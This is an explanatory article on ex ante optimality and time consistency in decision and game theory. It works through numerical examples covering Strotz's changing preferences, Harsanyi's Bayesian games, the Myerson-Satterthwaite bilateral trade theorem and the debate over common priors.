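# Ex Ante Optimality and Time Consistency in Game Theory and Economics

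## Choosing a plan and choosing an act

Ex ante optimality and time consistency are two standards for judging a plan. A plan is ex ante optimal if, before any information arrives, it has the highest expected payoff of all available plans. It is time-consistent if its maker would not want to change it at any later point they reach. In simple problems the same plan meets both standards, but in others it does not. For example, a government that has promised low inflation may later gain from surprise inflation, and a firm that has threatened a price war may prefer peace once a rival has entered the market. Economists and game theorists have studied conflicts between the two standards since the 1950s. Philosophers have a related debate about updateless decision theory, the view that an agent should follow the policy rated best by its prior beliefs, whatever it has since observed.

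Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Game theorists draw a situation that unfolds over time as a tree, called the extensive form. Either a player or chance moves at each branching point, and the payoffs are at the tips. Players often move without knowing everything that has happened, so the tree also marks information sets, which are groups of decision points that the player moving cannot tell apart. A strategy, or policy, specifies an act for each of the player's information sets, including those the player cannot reach by following it.

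### A walk and a forecast

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses a problem with only one player. Someone is going walking in the Lake District tomorrow and must decide whether to take a waterproof. They can first buy today's newspaper, which has the forecast, for one unit of utility. A walker who buys the newspaper and takes the waterproof gets 9 if it rains and 14 if it stays dry. One who buys the newspaper but leaves the waterproof at home gets 4 if it rains and 19 if it stays dry. Each payoff is one higher if the walker doesn't buy the newspaper.

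Huntley and Troffaes give no probabilities, because their theorems do without them. Suppose that the paper forecasts rain with probability 0.4, that rain follows such a forecast with probability 0.8, and that it follows a dry forecast with probability 0.1. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10, and leaving it is worth 7. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 13.5 and leaving it 17.5. With two signals and two acts there are four policies:

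| Policy | After a rain forecast (0.4) | After a dry forecast (0.6) | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take it | 10 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 10 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 7 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Always leave it | 7 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

The best policy is to follow the forecast. A walker who made no plan, but read the forecast and then picked the better act, would do the same.

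Backward induction gives the same answer. Turocy and von Stengel define it in *Game Theory* (2003) as finding the best choice at the last moves, taking those choices as given, and working back towards the start. The best choices at the last moves here are worth 10 and 17.5, so buying the paper is worth 14.5. Without the paper, the overall chance of rain is 0.38, and the walker does best to leave the waterproof at home, which is worth 14.3. Buying the paper is therefore better by 0.2, and a free paper would have added 1.2. Free information can never lower the expected payoff in a problem like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits I. J. Good with proving in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser always seeks free evidence that may bear on the decision.

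Someone might judge a choice at three stages of the walk. Ex ante, the walker has not seen the forecast; at the interim stage, the walker has seen the forecast but not the weather; ex post, the walker knows both. A walker who trusts a dry forecast and gets soaked ends up with 4, when the waterproof would have brought 9. This is ex post regret. It is not a sign of time inconsistency, because the walker would make the same choice again given the same forecast.

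In a game with several players, each player's private information is called their type, and a common prior is a single probability distribution that all players update on their private information to form their beliefs. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) give a different measure of a strategy for each stage. Ex ante, a player averages over all players' types. At the interim stage, the player knows their own type and averages over the others' types given that knowledge. Ex post, no averaging remains. The stage also matters when judging outcomes for a whole society. Holmstrom and Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983) distinguishes six concepts of efficiency, according to when people's welfare is evaluated and whether their incentives are taken into account. It includes an example of a rule that is efficient even when incentives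 are considered, but that everyone in the economy may vote to reject.

### Why planning ahead and choosing late agree

Write f for a policy, f(s) for the act it prescribes after signal s, and U(a | s) for the expected payoff of act a given that signal. The value of the policy is then

V(f) = Σ P(s) × U(f(s) | s),

where the sum runs over all signals. The act prescribed after a rain forecast appears in the rain term and nowhere else, and likewise for the dry forecast. To make the sum as large as possible, one can therefore make each term as large as possible separately. Provided P(s) is above zero, maximising P(s) × U(a | s) means choosing the act with the highest U(a | s), and a person who has just seen s and wants the best act faces exactly that task.

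The converse also holds. If a policy prescribes an inferior act after some signal of positive probability, replacing that act with the better one raises the total. Packing the waterproof after a dry forecast loses 17.5 − 13.5 = 4. A dry forecast has probability 0.6, so the expected loss is 2.4, which is the whole difference between "always take it" (12.1) and "follow the forecast" (14.5).

Signals of probability zero are an exception. They add nothing to the sum whatever the policy prescribes, so an ex ante optimal policy may prescribe a foolish act after such a signal. Huntley and Troffaes therefore state the agreement between the two methods only for trees whose chance branches all have non-zero probability. The exception seems minor in one-person problems, but it matters a good deal in games, because when a player's threat works, the situation in which they would have to carry it out has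 probability zero.

### What the argument takes for granted

The walker's preferences stay fixed. They use the same function U to rank policies the day before the walk and to rank acts on the morning of the walk. Their beliefs that morning are their earlier beliefs updated on the forecast.

The walker also has perfect recall, which means never forgetting what one knew or did earlier. Someone who forgot the forecast overnight could not carry out a policy that depends on it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite as well known the result that optimal and time-consistent strategies are the same whenever the decision maker has perfect recall. Their paper studies the problems that arise without it.

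Finally, the payoff after one signal must not depend on what the policy prescribes for another, or on what anyone expects the policy to be. This condition can fail if the walker has a friend who owns no waterproof and must decide before the forecast is published whether to join the walk. Her company is worth 5 to the walker, and she will come only if she expects the walker to bring the waterproof whatever the forecast. If she believes the walker will always take it, that policy is worth 12.1 + 5 = 17.1, well above the 14.5 the walker gets without her. But once she has agreed to come and the forecast is dry, leaving the waterproof at home is still worth 4 more than carrying it, so the walker would drop the plan. If she foresees this, she stays at home and the walker gets 14.5.

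If she stays at home and the walker follows the forecast, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. If she comes along and the walker always takes the waterproof, their strategies are not an equilibrium, because the walker could gain 2.4 by switching to following the forecast. The formula fails here because both terms depend on her decision, which depends on the whole of f. Changing the act after a dry forecast therefore changes the payoff after a forecast of rain.

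Expected utility is an assumption too. In *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) describe an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after learning which party has won an election, so there are again four policies. Suppose the investor likes uniformity and ranks "reactor whoever wins" first, "wind farm whoever wins" second and both mixed plans last. "Wind farm whoever wins" then passes a separate check at each election result, because changing the choice for only one result produces a mixed plan, but it is not the best policy. No expected-utility maximiser could have this ranking, because the sum above cannot represent a taste for uniformity. Grant and colleagues prove that, for someone who judges each revision by its effect on the whole plan, passing these checks guarantees optimality exactly when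 preferences obey a version of the sure-thing principle. Roughly, this principle says that anyone who would prefer A after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, should prefer A without knowing.

Each of the following cases either breaks one of these conditions or casts doubt on the ex ante stage itself. An absent-minded driver lacks perfect recall. A government that promises low inflation faces a public whose behaviour, like the friend's, depends on what it expects the government to do. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, tells students that the ex ante stage is only a metaphor. Nobody really assumes that players start out equally ignorant and then learn their types, only that equilibrium can be analysed as if they did. If the stage never took place, it is less obvious why a player should care which strategy would have been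 best at it.

### Strotz on changing tastes

In economics, the subject began with preferences that change over time. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a spending plan will stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. Strotz believed nobody had analysed the problem before, though he credited Paul Samuelson, Friedrich Hayek and Maurice Allais in a footnote with alluding to it.

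In the model, a consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period and faces no risk. The consumer maximises a weighted sum of the satisfaction from consumption at each date, so the result depends on the weights. A weight may depend on the calendar date. For example, someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and the weight on that day stays the same as it approaches. A weight may instead depend on how far off the day is, in which case it usually grows as the day comes nearer.

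Suppose a consumer in 1956 has 210 units to spend over three years and gives satisfaction a weight of 1 this year, 0.6 next year and 0.5 the year after. Under Strotz's rule, the best plan equalises weighted marginal satisfaction across dates. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, that means spending in proportion to the weights: 100 in 1956, 60 in 1957 and 50 in 1958. A year later 110 units remain, as planned, but 1957 is now the present and has weight 1, while 1958 has weight 0.6. The consumer therefore spends about 69 and leaves 41, instead of the planned 60 and 50, despite having learned nothing new.

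If the weights had been 1, 0.5 and 0.25, each year would have had twice the weight of the next, whichever year the consumer was choosing in, and the consumer would have confirmed the plan. Strotz called this the harmony case. In this model it arises only when the weight on a date t years away is k^t for some constant k, meaning the person discounts the future at a constant rate.

Outside the harmony case, a person who does not foresee the problem will keep making plans and breaking them, typically as a spendthrift. Strotz described two responses for someone who does foresee it. One is precommitment, an earlier act that removes or penalises later options. For example, in 1956 the consumer could put 50 units into an account that opens only in 1958. The other, for those who cannot commit themselves in this way, is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will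 actually follow. In the example, a consistent planner takes the 1957 split of 69 and 41 as given when deciding how much to spend in 1956. With logarithmic satisfaction, the answer happens to be 100 again, so foresight alone changes nothing in this example. By the 1956 weights, the outcome is worse than the original plan, so the consumer would pay something for the locked account.

Strotz thought people often pay to bind themselves. Examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, joining the army, and Strotz's own decision to forgo interest by taking an academic salary in twelve instalments rather than nine. Strotz believed that most people start out overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount at a constant rate. The evidence is anecdotal, and much of it has other explanations, as Strotz conceded about buying on credit, but the logical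 result does not depend on it. Strotz's explanation for why people do not bind themselves more often was that they are uncertain what they will want or what will happen, so they also pay to keep options open.

Strotz argued that a person has no reason to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was optimal yesterday, and that trying today to bind tomorrow's choices is just as rational as setting yesterday's plan aside. Updateless decision theory advises nearly the opposite, although it concerns what an agent has observed rather than what it has come to want. Strotz was less sure whose wishes an outsider should respect. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and left open which of them should have the say over an irrevocable trust.

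### Two uses of "consistent"

In a survey of work on changing utility functions, Shefrin (2025) applies the term "dynamic inconsistency" both to people who keep procrastinating and to people who abandon their contingency plans as events unfold. "Inconsistent" sounds like a criticism in both cases, and "consistent" is often praise. *Time Consistency*, a post on the Money and Banking blog, defines a time-consistent policy as one on which a future policymaker has no opportunity or no incentive to renege, which is clearly desirable.

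Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use "consistent" differently. They call a policy consistent if the choice at each date is the best available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that policymakers will choose in the same way later. This is discretion, meaning that policymakers choose afresh at each date and no earlier promise binds them. Kydland and Prescott show that the consistent policy is generally not optimal, because choosing this way leaves out the effect of later choices on what people did earlier in anticipation of them. In the story of the friend, the consistent policy is to follow the forecast, which brings 14.5, and the plan worth 17.1 is inconsistent.

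## A buyer and a seller with private values

A seller owns one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Both could gain from a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, but economists have proved that, under standard assumptions, no form of voluntary bargaining brings about every such trade. The buyer and seller could achieve all of these trades by signing a contract before either learned their own value, but some buyers and sellers would want to back out once they learned it.

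### Beliefs about beliefs

Before the late 1960s, game theorists had no workable way to analyse such a situation. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this to an infinite regress of beliefs. The price a seller asks depends on what the seller believes about the buyer's value. It also depends on what the seller thinks the buyer believes about the seller's value, because that affects how hard the buyer will bargain. The next level is what the seller thinks the buyer thinks the seller believes about the buyer's value, and so on without end. Each level after the first is a probability distribution over the possible distributions one level down.

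Harsanyi solved this by assuming that chance draws the players' types together from a common prior. Suppose each trader's value is either low or high. Both are low with probability 0.4, both are high with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. A seller with a low value then believes that the buyer's value is low with probability 0.8. This seller also knows that a low-value buyer believes the seller's value is low with probability 0.8, while a high-value buyer believes this with probability 0.2. The seller can work out every higher level of belief by the same arithmetic, so nobody has to form these beliefs one by one.

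Uncertainty about the rules of the game thus becomes uncertainty about a chance move, which game theorists already knew how to handle. This works only if the players' actual beliefs come from a common prior. Harsanyi at first assumed that they do, and waited until Part III to discuss whether to expect this.

Harsanyi gave three accounts of when the lottery takes place and who takes part in it. In the random-vector model, the buyer and the seller are there from the start, and chance then gives each of them a value. This implies that each exists for at least a moment without knowing what the object is worth to them, an assumption Harsanyi called unrealistic. In the prior-lottery model, chance picks the buyer and the seller themselves from populations of possible buyers and sellers. Harsanyi thought this the best picture of how such situations arise, as seen by an outsider who knows everything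 both traders know but nothing that only one of them knows. Formally it is not a game, though, because the definition of a game requires the players' identities to be fixed before the first move.

Reinhard Selten suggested the posterior-lottery model, in which every possible type is a separate player. With two possible values on each side, there are two sellers and two buyers. All four choose what to do, then a lottery selects one seller and one buyer to trade while the others get nothing. Two of the players are fictitious, but all four know their own values throughout. The model also works when the players' beliefs do not fit a single distribution.

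Harsanyi regarded the three models as essentially equivalent. Lecture notes from Ohio State University likewise state that each equilibrium of the game in which players choose whole strategies ex ante has a matching equilibrium in the game whose players are types. But the models differ in what the ex ante average means. In the random-vector model, it is the payoff a real person expects before learning their value. Selten's model has no such person, because every player has always known their value.

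### Equilibrium before and after players learn their types

The argument about the walker's forecast also applies to a player in a game, with types in place of signals, as long as the other players' strategies stay fixed. The ex ante payoff is an average over the player's types, so a strategy that assigns every type its best act is also best ex ante. Conversely, if a type with probability p could gain d by acting differently, changing the strategy for that type alone would raise the ex ante payoff by p × d. So when every type has positive probability, the ex ante and interim equilibria are the same. If values vary continuously, each value has probability zero, and Harsanyi's version of the theorem allows exceptions for a set of values with total probability zero.

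Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which each trader has two possible values for an object. It is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer. Each value has probability 0.5, and the two traders' values are independent. Myerson calls a trader weak if they would accept more prices (a seller at 0 or a buyer at 100) and strong otherwise. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a trade at the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is honest, an honest weak seller sells at 10 or 50, for an expected profit of 30. By claiming a value of 80, this seller would sell only to a weak buyer, but at 90, for an expected profit of 45. Lying therefore raises the seller's expected profit by 15 at the interim stage and by 7.5 ex ante, because the seller is weak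 half the time. Honesty is not an equilibrium at either stage.

If both were honest anyway, each would expect 17.5 ex ante and every worthwhile trade would take place. In one equilibrium of the actual game, weak traders claim to be strong with probability 0.6, and each side expects only 10. The theorem doesn't help here because it compares two stages of one game. It does not show whether people choosing the rules together would choose the same rules at both stages.

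### Immediate and delayed commitment

The normal form of a game is a table of whole strategies with their ex ante payoffs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern held that players can safely restrict their attention to it, and Harsanyi's theorem supports them for equilibria. Harsanyi's warning was about other ways of solving a game, especially when the players can make binding agreements. In the sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi used a numerical example of such a game to argue that the normal form is often a highly unsatisfactory representation of the situation. It treats the players as if they could commit themselves immediately, before they know their types, but in a Bayesian game their commitment is delayed until after they know them.

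To illustrate the difference, suppose Myerson's traders could sign the following contract before learning their values. The object goes to whoever reports the higher value, and the buyer pays the seller 62.5 after reporting 100 or 12.5 after reporting 20, whether or not the object changes hands. Neither trader can gain by lying if the other is honest. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and each side expects to gain 17.5, half of the largest possible total, so there is good reason to recommend the contract if only ex ante payoffs are considered. But a strong seller, who values the object at 80, receives 37.5 on average and has a one-half chance of giving it up, for an expected loss of 2.5. A strong buyer expects to lose the same amount. If the traders first meet when they already know their values, the strong ones will not sign.

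Harsanyi's remedy was what he called the semi-normal form. It keeps the whole strategies but lists each type's expected payoff separately, so the table shows the loss of 2.5, which an average over types would hide.

### What voluntary trade costs

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, measured how much the traders lose by meeting too late. They allowed values to fall anywhere in a range. In their main example, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two trade whenever v is above c, their total expected gains are

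∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵛ (v − c) dc dv = ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6.

Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a type of contract that secures all of this if the parties sign before learning their values. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism, because each party pays the expected cost that their report imposes on the other. A buyer who reports v takes the object from any seller with a value below v, which costs the seller ∫₀ᵛ c dc = v²/2 on average. A seller who reports c keeps the object from any buyer with a value below c, which costs the buyer c²/2 on average. Each pays the other for this, and a fixed payment of 1/4 from the buyer evens out the two sides. Altogether the buyer pays

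1/4 + v²/2 − c²/2,

again whether or not they trade. A buyer with value v who reports r gets the object with probability r, and so expects vr − r²/2 − 1/12. This is largest when r = v, which means that honesty is best, and an honest buyer expects v²/2 − 1/12. The average over all values is 1/12, and the seller expects the same.

A buyer whose value is below about 0.41 now expects a loss, as does a seller whose value is above about 0.59. A buyer with value 0 still expects to pay 1/12. Ex ante, this expected payment was worth accepting for the gains that a higher value would have brought, but a buyer who knows that the value is 0 can no longer get those gains.

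The equivalence theorem still holds. A buyer who secretly kept the right to leave, while the seller stayed bound, would expect about 0.106 ex ante instead of 0.083. A buyer who has this right does better at both stages by using it at low values, so the contract works by removing it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme can be both efficient and voluntary. The revelation principle let them cover all bargaining games at once. For any equilibrium of any game, a mediator could ask both parties for their values and then carry out what they would have done in that equilibrium. Honesty would then be an equilibrium with the same outcome, so it is enough to study schemes that make honesty an equilibrium.

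Suppose that under such a scheme the object always goes to the party who values it more. A buyer whose value is slightly above v can claim a value of v, get the object as often as a buyer with value v does, and gain slightly more from it. To remove the incentive to do this, the buyer's expected payoff must rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of getting the object, which here is v. A buyer with value v therefore expects v²/2 more than a buyer with value 0, and the average buyer expects 1/6 more. Similarly, the average seller expects 1/6 more than a seller with value 1. Total expected gains must then equal 1/3 plus the payoffs of the buyer with value 0 and the seller with value 1. But total expected gains are only 1/6, so those two payoffs add up to −1/6, and at least one of the two would do better not to take part. An outsider could persuade everyone to take part with a subsidy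 of 1/6, equal to the total expected gains from trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, without a subsidy and with every type willing to take part, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that take place. Under efficient trade the average difference is only 1/3. The parties lose the least by giving up the least valuable trades, and dropping all those with a difference below 1/4 raises the average to exactly 1/2. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades then fail, but expected gains are still 9/64, or about 84% of the efficient amount.

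An ordinary way of bargaining does this well. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game where both parties name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v is at least 1/4 above c. For example, a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller with value 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

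A simpler scheme fixes the price at 1/2 and lets either party refuse, for expected gains of 1/8. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that such schemes can achieve at least half of the efficient gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. They also avoid the regress of beliefs, since each party does best to accept a good price and refuse a bad one, whatever the other's value. Brown University's notes call strategies of this kind an ex post equilibrium and show that some games have no such equilibrium.

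Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an exception to their impossibility result. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Their theorem assumes that values can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, and that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to the traders. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible without the second assumption if, for instance, the traders are sufficiently averse to risk. They also cite results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

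Who owns the object at the start also matters. Other notes from Ohio State University change the uniform example so that each party owns half of the object. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of the value they reported. Reporting honestly is an equilibrium, the object always goes to the party who values it more, and each party expects to gain at least 1/24 compared with keeping their half. Neither party knows when reporting whether they will buy or sell, so the temptation to overstate their value as a seller offsets the temptation to understate it as a buyer.

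### Six kinds of efficiency

An arrangement is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. When people have private information, the definition must also specify when to judge their welfare and which alternatives to consider. Holmstrom and Myerson define six concepts of efficiency by combining three stages with two sets of alternatives. Welfare can be judged for each person on average over their types (ex ante), for each type of each person (interim), or for each person under every combination of types (ex post). The alternatives can be all conceivable rules, or only those that give people an incentive to be honest.

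For a given set of alternatives, a rule that is efficient ex ante is also efficient at the interim stage, because an alternative that was better for every type would also be better on average. Myerson's two-type example shows that the converse fails. The first row of the table is the contract signed in advance. The other three rows are plans that Myerson considers for a mediator whom every type can refuse. These three plans differ in how much profit a strong trader makes when trading with a weak one.

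| Plan | Chance of trade between a weak and a strong trader | Strong trader expects | Weak trader expects | Ex ante average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed in advance, no right to refuse | 1 | −2.5 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| Strong trader's profit is 0 | 5/6 | 0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Strong trader's profit is 10 | 5/8 | 3.1 | 28.1 | 15.6 |
| Strong trader's profit is 20 | 1/2 | 5 | 25 | 15 |

The more a strong trader earns from a sale, the more a weak trader is tempted to pose as strong. The mediator can deter this only by letting more of those trades fail. Among plans that every type would accept, the one with zero profit is best ex ante, so two people who did not yet know their types would choose it. A strong seller would prefer the plan in the last row, which Myerson's generalisation of the Nash bargaining solution also selects. All three plans are efficient at the interim stage, given the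 incentive constraints, because moving from one to another always hurts either the strong types or the weak ones.

A rule that is efficient at the interim stage may not last. No alternative is better for every type, but the types that would object to a change may not be present. Suppose that the plan with zero profit is in force and that two strong traders, who both prefer the plan in the last row, can vote to switch to it. If only strong traders vote to switch, they learn from a unanimous vote that the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20, so there is no trade to make and neither gains from the change. The vote does no harm here, but Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of an efficient rule that everyone might vote to reject. They call a rule durable if it can withstand such votes, and prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

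Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, reformulated the problem in terms of when people commit themselves. If they can agree on a mechanism before they learn their private information, there are arguments that they can reach an efficient outcome, given the limits that incentives impose. If they negotiate afterwards, their proposals and refusals may reveal information, which can further restrict what they can achieve, to an extent that depends on the rules of negotiation. Crawford found at least one set of rules under which late negotiators can reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as people who committed early. The traders with values between 0 and 1 still face Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 9/64, because it comes from each trader's right to walk away and holds for any rules of negotiation that preserve that right.

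### Learning too much before signing

Contracting late can leave people worse off even if nobody has private information. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that public information can make insurance impossible if it arrives before people have signed a contract. Suppose that hail will hit exactly one of two farms, each with probability 0.5. The farm that escapes will produce 49 sacks of grain and the other will produce 1. Each farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with, so they dislike risk. Without insurance, each farmer's satisfaction is equally likely to be 7 or 1, so it is 4 on average. If they agree in advance to share the harvest equally, each is sure of 25 sacks and a satisfaction of 5.

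Now suppose that, before the farmers have agreed on anything, a perfect forecast reveals which farm the hail will hit. The lucky farmer then has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected satisfaction, judged before the forecast, falls back to 4. A free forecast could only help the walker, who was deciding alone, but this one also reaches the other farmer, whose consent is needed for any agreement. A certain 16 sacks would give a satisfaction of 4, so each farmer would give up as many as 9 of their 25 sacks to delay the forecast until they had signed.

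## Players without a common prior

The calculations for the buyer and the seller all assumed a common prior, but players' beliefs sometimes do not fit any single distribution. Even when they do, the players may never have held that distribution at an earlier time.

### Beliefs that fit no single distribution

Suppose that player 1 is of type A or B and player 2 is of type C or D. Type A assigns probability 2/3 to C, type B assigns probability 2/3 to D, and both types of player 2 think A and B equally likely. All this is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

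If a joint distribution p produced these beliefs, player 1's beliefs would require p(A,C) = 2p(A,D) and p(B,D) = 2p(B,C). Player 2's would require p(A,C) = p(B,C) and p(A,D) = p(B,D). Together these give

p(A,C) = 2p(A,D) = 2p(B,D) = 4p(B,C) = 4p(A,C).

So p(A,C) must be zero, and then the other three probabilities are zero too, but the four must add up to 1. Player 1 thinks the types tend to match, A with C and B with D, while player 2 thinks they are independent.

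The players can bet on whether their types match. Player 2 pays player 1 one unit if they match, and player 1 pays player 2 1.5 units if they do not. Types A and B each expect to gain 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/6, while C and D each expect to gain 1/2 × 1.5 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. Since every type accepts, neither player learns anything from the other's acceptance.

With a common prior, no such bet could exist. If every type of player 1 expected to gain, player 1's average gain under the prior would be positive. The same would hold for player 2. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages must add up to zero.

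In finite models the converse is also true. If there is no common prior, some bet gives every type of every player a positive expected gain. In *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, Hellman and Pintér (2024) trace this theorem to Stephen Morris's 1991 doctoral thesis and to independent work by Yossi Feinberg in 1995. Morris published it in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994), a study of trade between people whose priors differ.

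Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, explains the theorem geometrically. A player's possible priors are the weighted averages of the beliefs of that player's types. Player 1's prior assigns probability 2/3 to a match whatever the weights on A and B, and player 2's assigns it 1/2 whatever the weights on C and D. The two sets of priors therefore have no member in common, and any number between 1/2 and 2/3 separates them. The bet above breaks even at 0.6, so it favours player 1 under all of player 1's priors and player 2 under all of player 2's. In general, if two such sets do not overlap, a flat surface separates them, and its equation gives the payments of a bet that each player expects to profit from.

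### Agreement and trade

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree", meaning that if their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. In the example, the players do agree to disagree, because it is common knowledge that player 1 assigns probability 2/3 to a match and player 2 assigns it probability 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to markets. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, describes an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner gives the low value probability 2/3 and so expects it to be worth 4/3. A potential buyer gives the high value probability 2/3 and expects 5/3. If these beliefs are common knowledge, it is also common knowledge that both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem shows that this cannot happen when risk-neutral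 people share a common prior. Lipman's asset pays the same to whoever holds it, whereas Myerson's buyer and seller could share a prior and still gain from trade because the object was worth more to one of them than to the other.

In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) takes the volume of trade on financial markets as evidence against common priors. People also trade to share risk or because they need cash, so the evidence is suggestive at best. People with a common prior can also hold very different beliefs, as long as their differences are not common knowledge. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) derives a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem, which limits how far the beliefs of two people with the same prior can differ when they receive different information about a yes-or-no question.

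### How rare common priors are

A test that goes back to Harsanyi shows how special beliefs with a common prior are. The test is to go round all four pairs, starting at (A,C), and multiply the ratios of probabilities that the players' beliefs imply. The ratio is 1/2 from (A,C) to (A,D), 1 from (A,D) to (B,D), 1/2 from (B,D) to (B,C), and 1 from (B,C) back to (A,C). The product is 1/4, but a common prior would make it 1. For the buyer and seller whose values were both low or both high with probability 0.4 each, the product is 1/4 × 4 × 1/4 × 4 = 1. If only the low-value seller's belief changes, from 0.8 to 0.81, the product falls to about 0.94 and the players no longer have a common prior.

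With two types on each side, the types' beliefs consist of four independent numbers, while a distribution over the four pairs has only three free numbers. Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, prove more generally that when any type of one player can meet any type of another, beliefs with a common prior form a vanishingly small part of all possible beliefs. Other structures can be exceptions. For example, if everyone knows that the pair (B,C) cannot occur, the remaining three pairs do not form a loop, and any beliefs about them have a common prior.

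If the players did start from one distribution and update it, their beliefs will pass the test, so it is a weak objection to say only that few conceivable beliefs would pass.

### Whether rational people should share a prior

In Part III of his paper on incomplete information, Harsanyi argued that one should analyse a situation with a common prior unless there is a special reason not to, but he also extended the theory to games that lack one. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, relied more on the common prior, because he needed it to derive correlated equilibrium from individual rationality.

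Aumann illustrates this form of equilibrium with the game of chicken, in which each of two players either yields or presses on. Both get 6 if both yield, and both get 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a mediator picks at random one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only their own move. A player told to press on knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 instead of 6. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or press on, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pressing on. Neither gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is 5. Aumann proved that players will behave as if they were following such a mediator if they share a prior over everything, including each other's choices, and it is common knowledge that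 they all maximise their expected payoffs.

To defend the common prior, Aumann contrasted probabilities with tastes. People ask experts how likely something is, but nobody can sensibly ask an expert what their own tastes should be. People with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but Aumann saw no rational basis for a difference between people who have always had the same information.

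The common prior also has a practical defence. In an example of Aumann's, one player's winnings are the other's losses. The first player can secure a win of 1, and the second can prevent a larger one. Each player has a safe act and two risky ones. If both take a risk, the first player wins 9 when their acts match and loses 9 when they do not. Without a common prior, the first player may think a match has probability 2/3 while the second thinks it has probability 1/3. Each then expects to win 3 from the other, which is more than the 2 that either could get by switching to the safe act. Aumann objected that such an "equilibrium" hides the conflict of interest that game theory is supposed to study. This is a good reason for theorists to want common priors, but people who bet against each other often both expect to win.

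Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not truly personal probabilities, even though Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. According to Hédoin, Morris found that most justifications for the common prior assumption are pragmatic. One is that without it a theorist could explain any behaviour by choosing the right priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes that claim and looks for results that still hold when priors differ.

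Hédoin also doubts that reason alone can determine beliefs about other people. Suppose there were rules for choosing a rational prior. Ann needs to predict what Bob will do, which depends on his prior. She has reason to use the rules only if she believes that Bob uses them too, and she cannot learn from the rules whether he does. This argument seems strongest for games with several equilibria, where reasonable expectations depend on what others expect. It is weaker for a question such as whether a coin is fair.

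Hanson (2006) defends common priors by asking where priors come from. Suppose two engineers have the same information but disagree about whether a bridge is safe, and both accept that their temperaments come from a genetic accident unrelated to the bridge. The optimist must admit that the accident could just as easily have made them the pessimist. Hanson concludes that Bayesians can have different priors only if they disagree enough about where those priors came from. In practice, people often do disagree about this.

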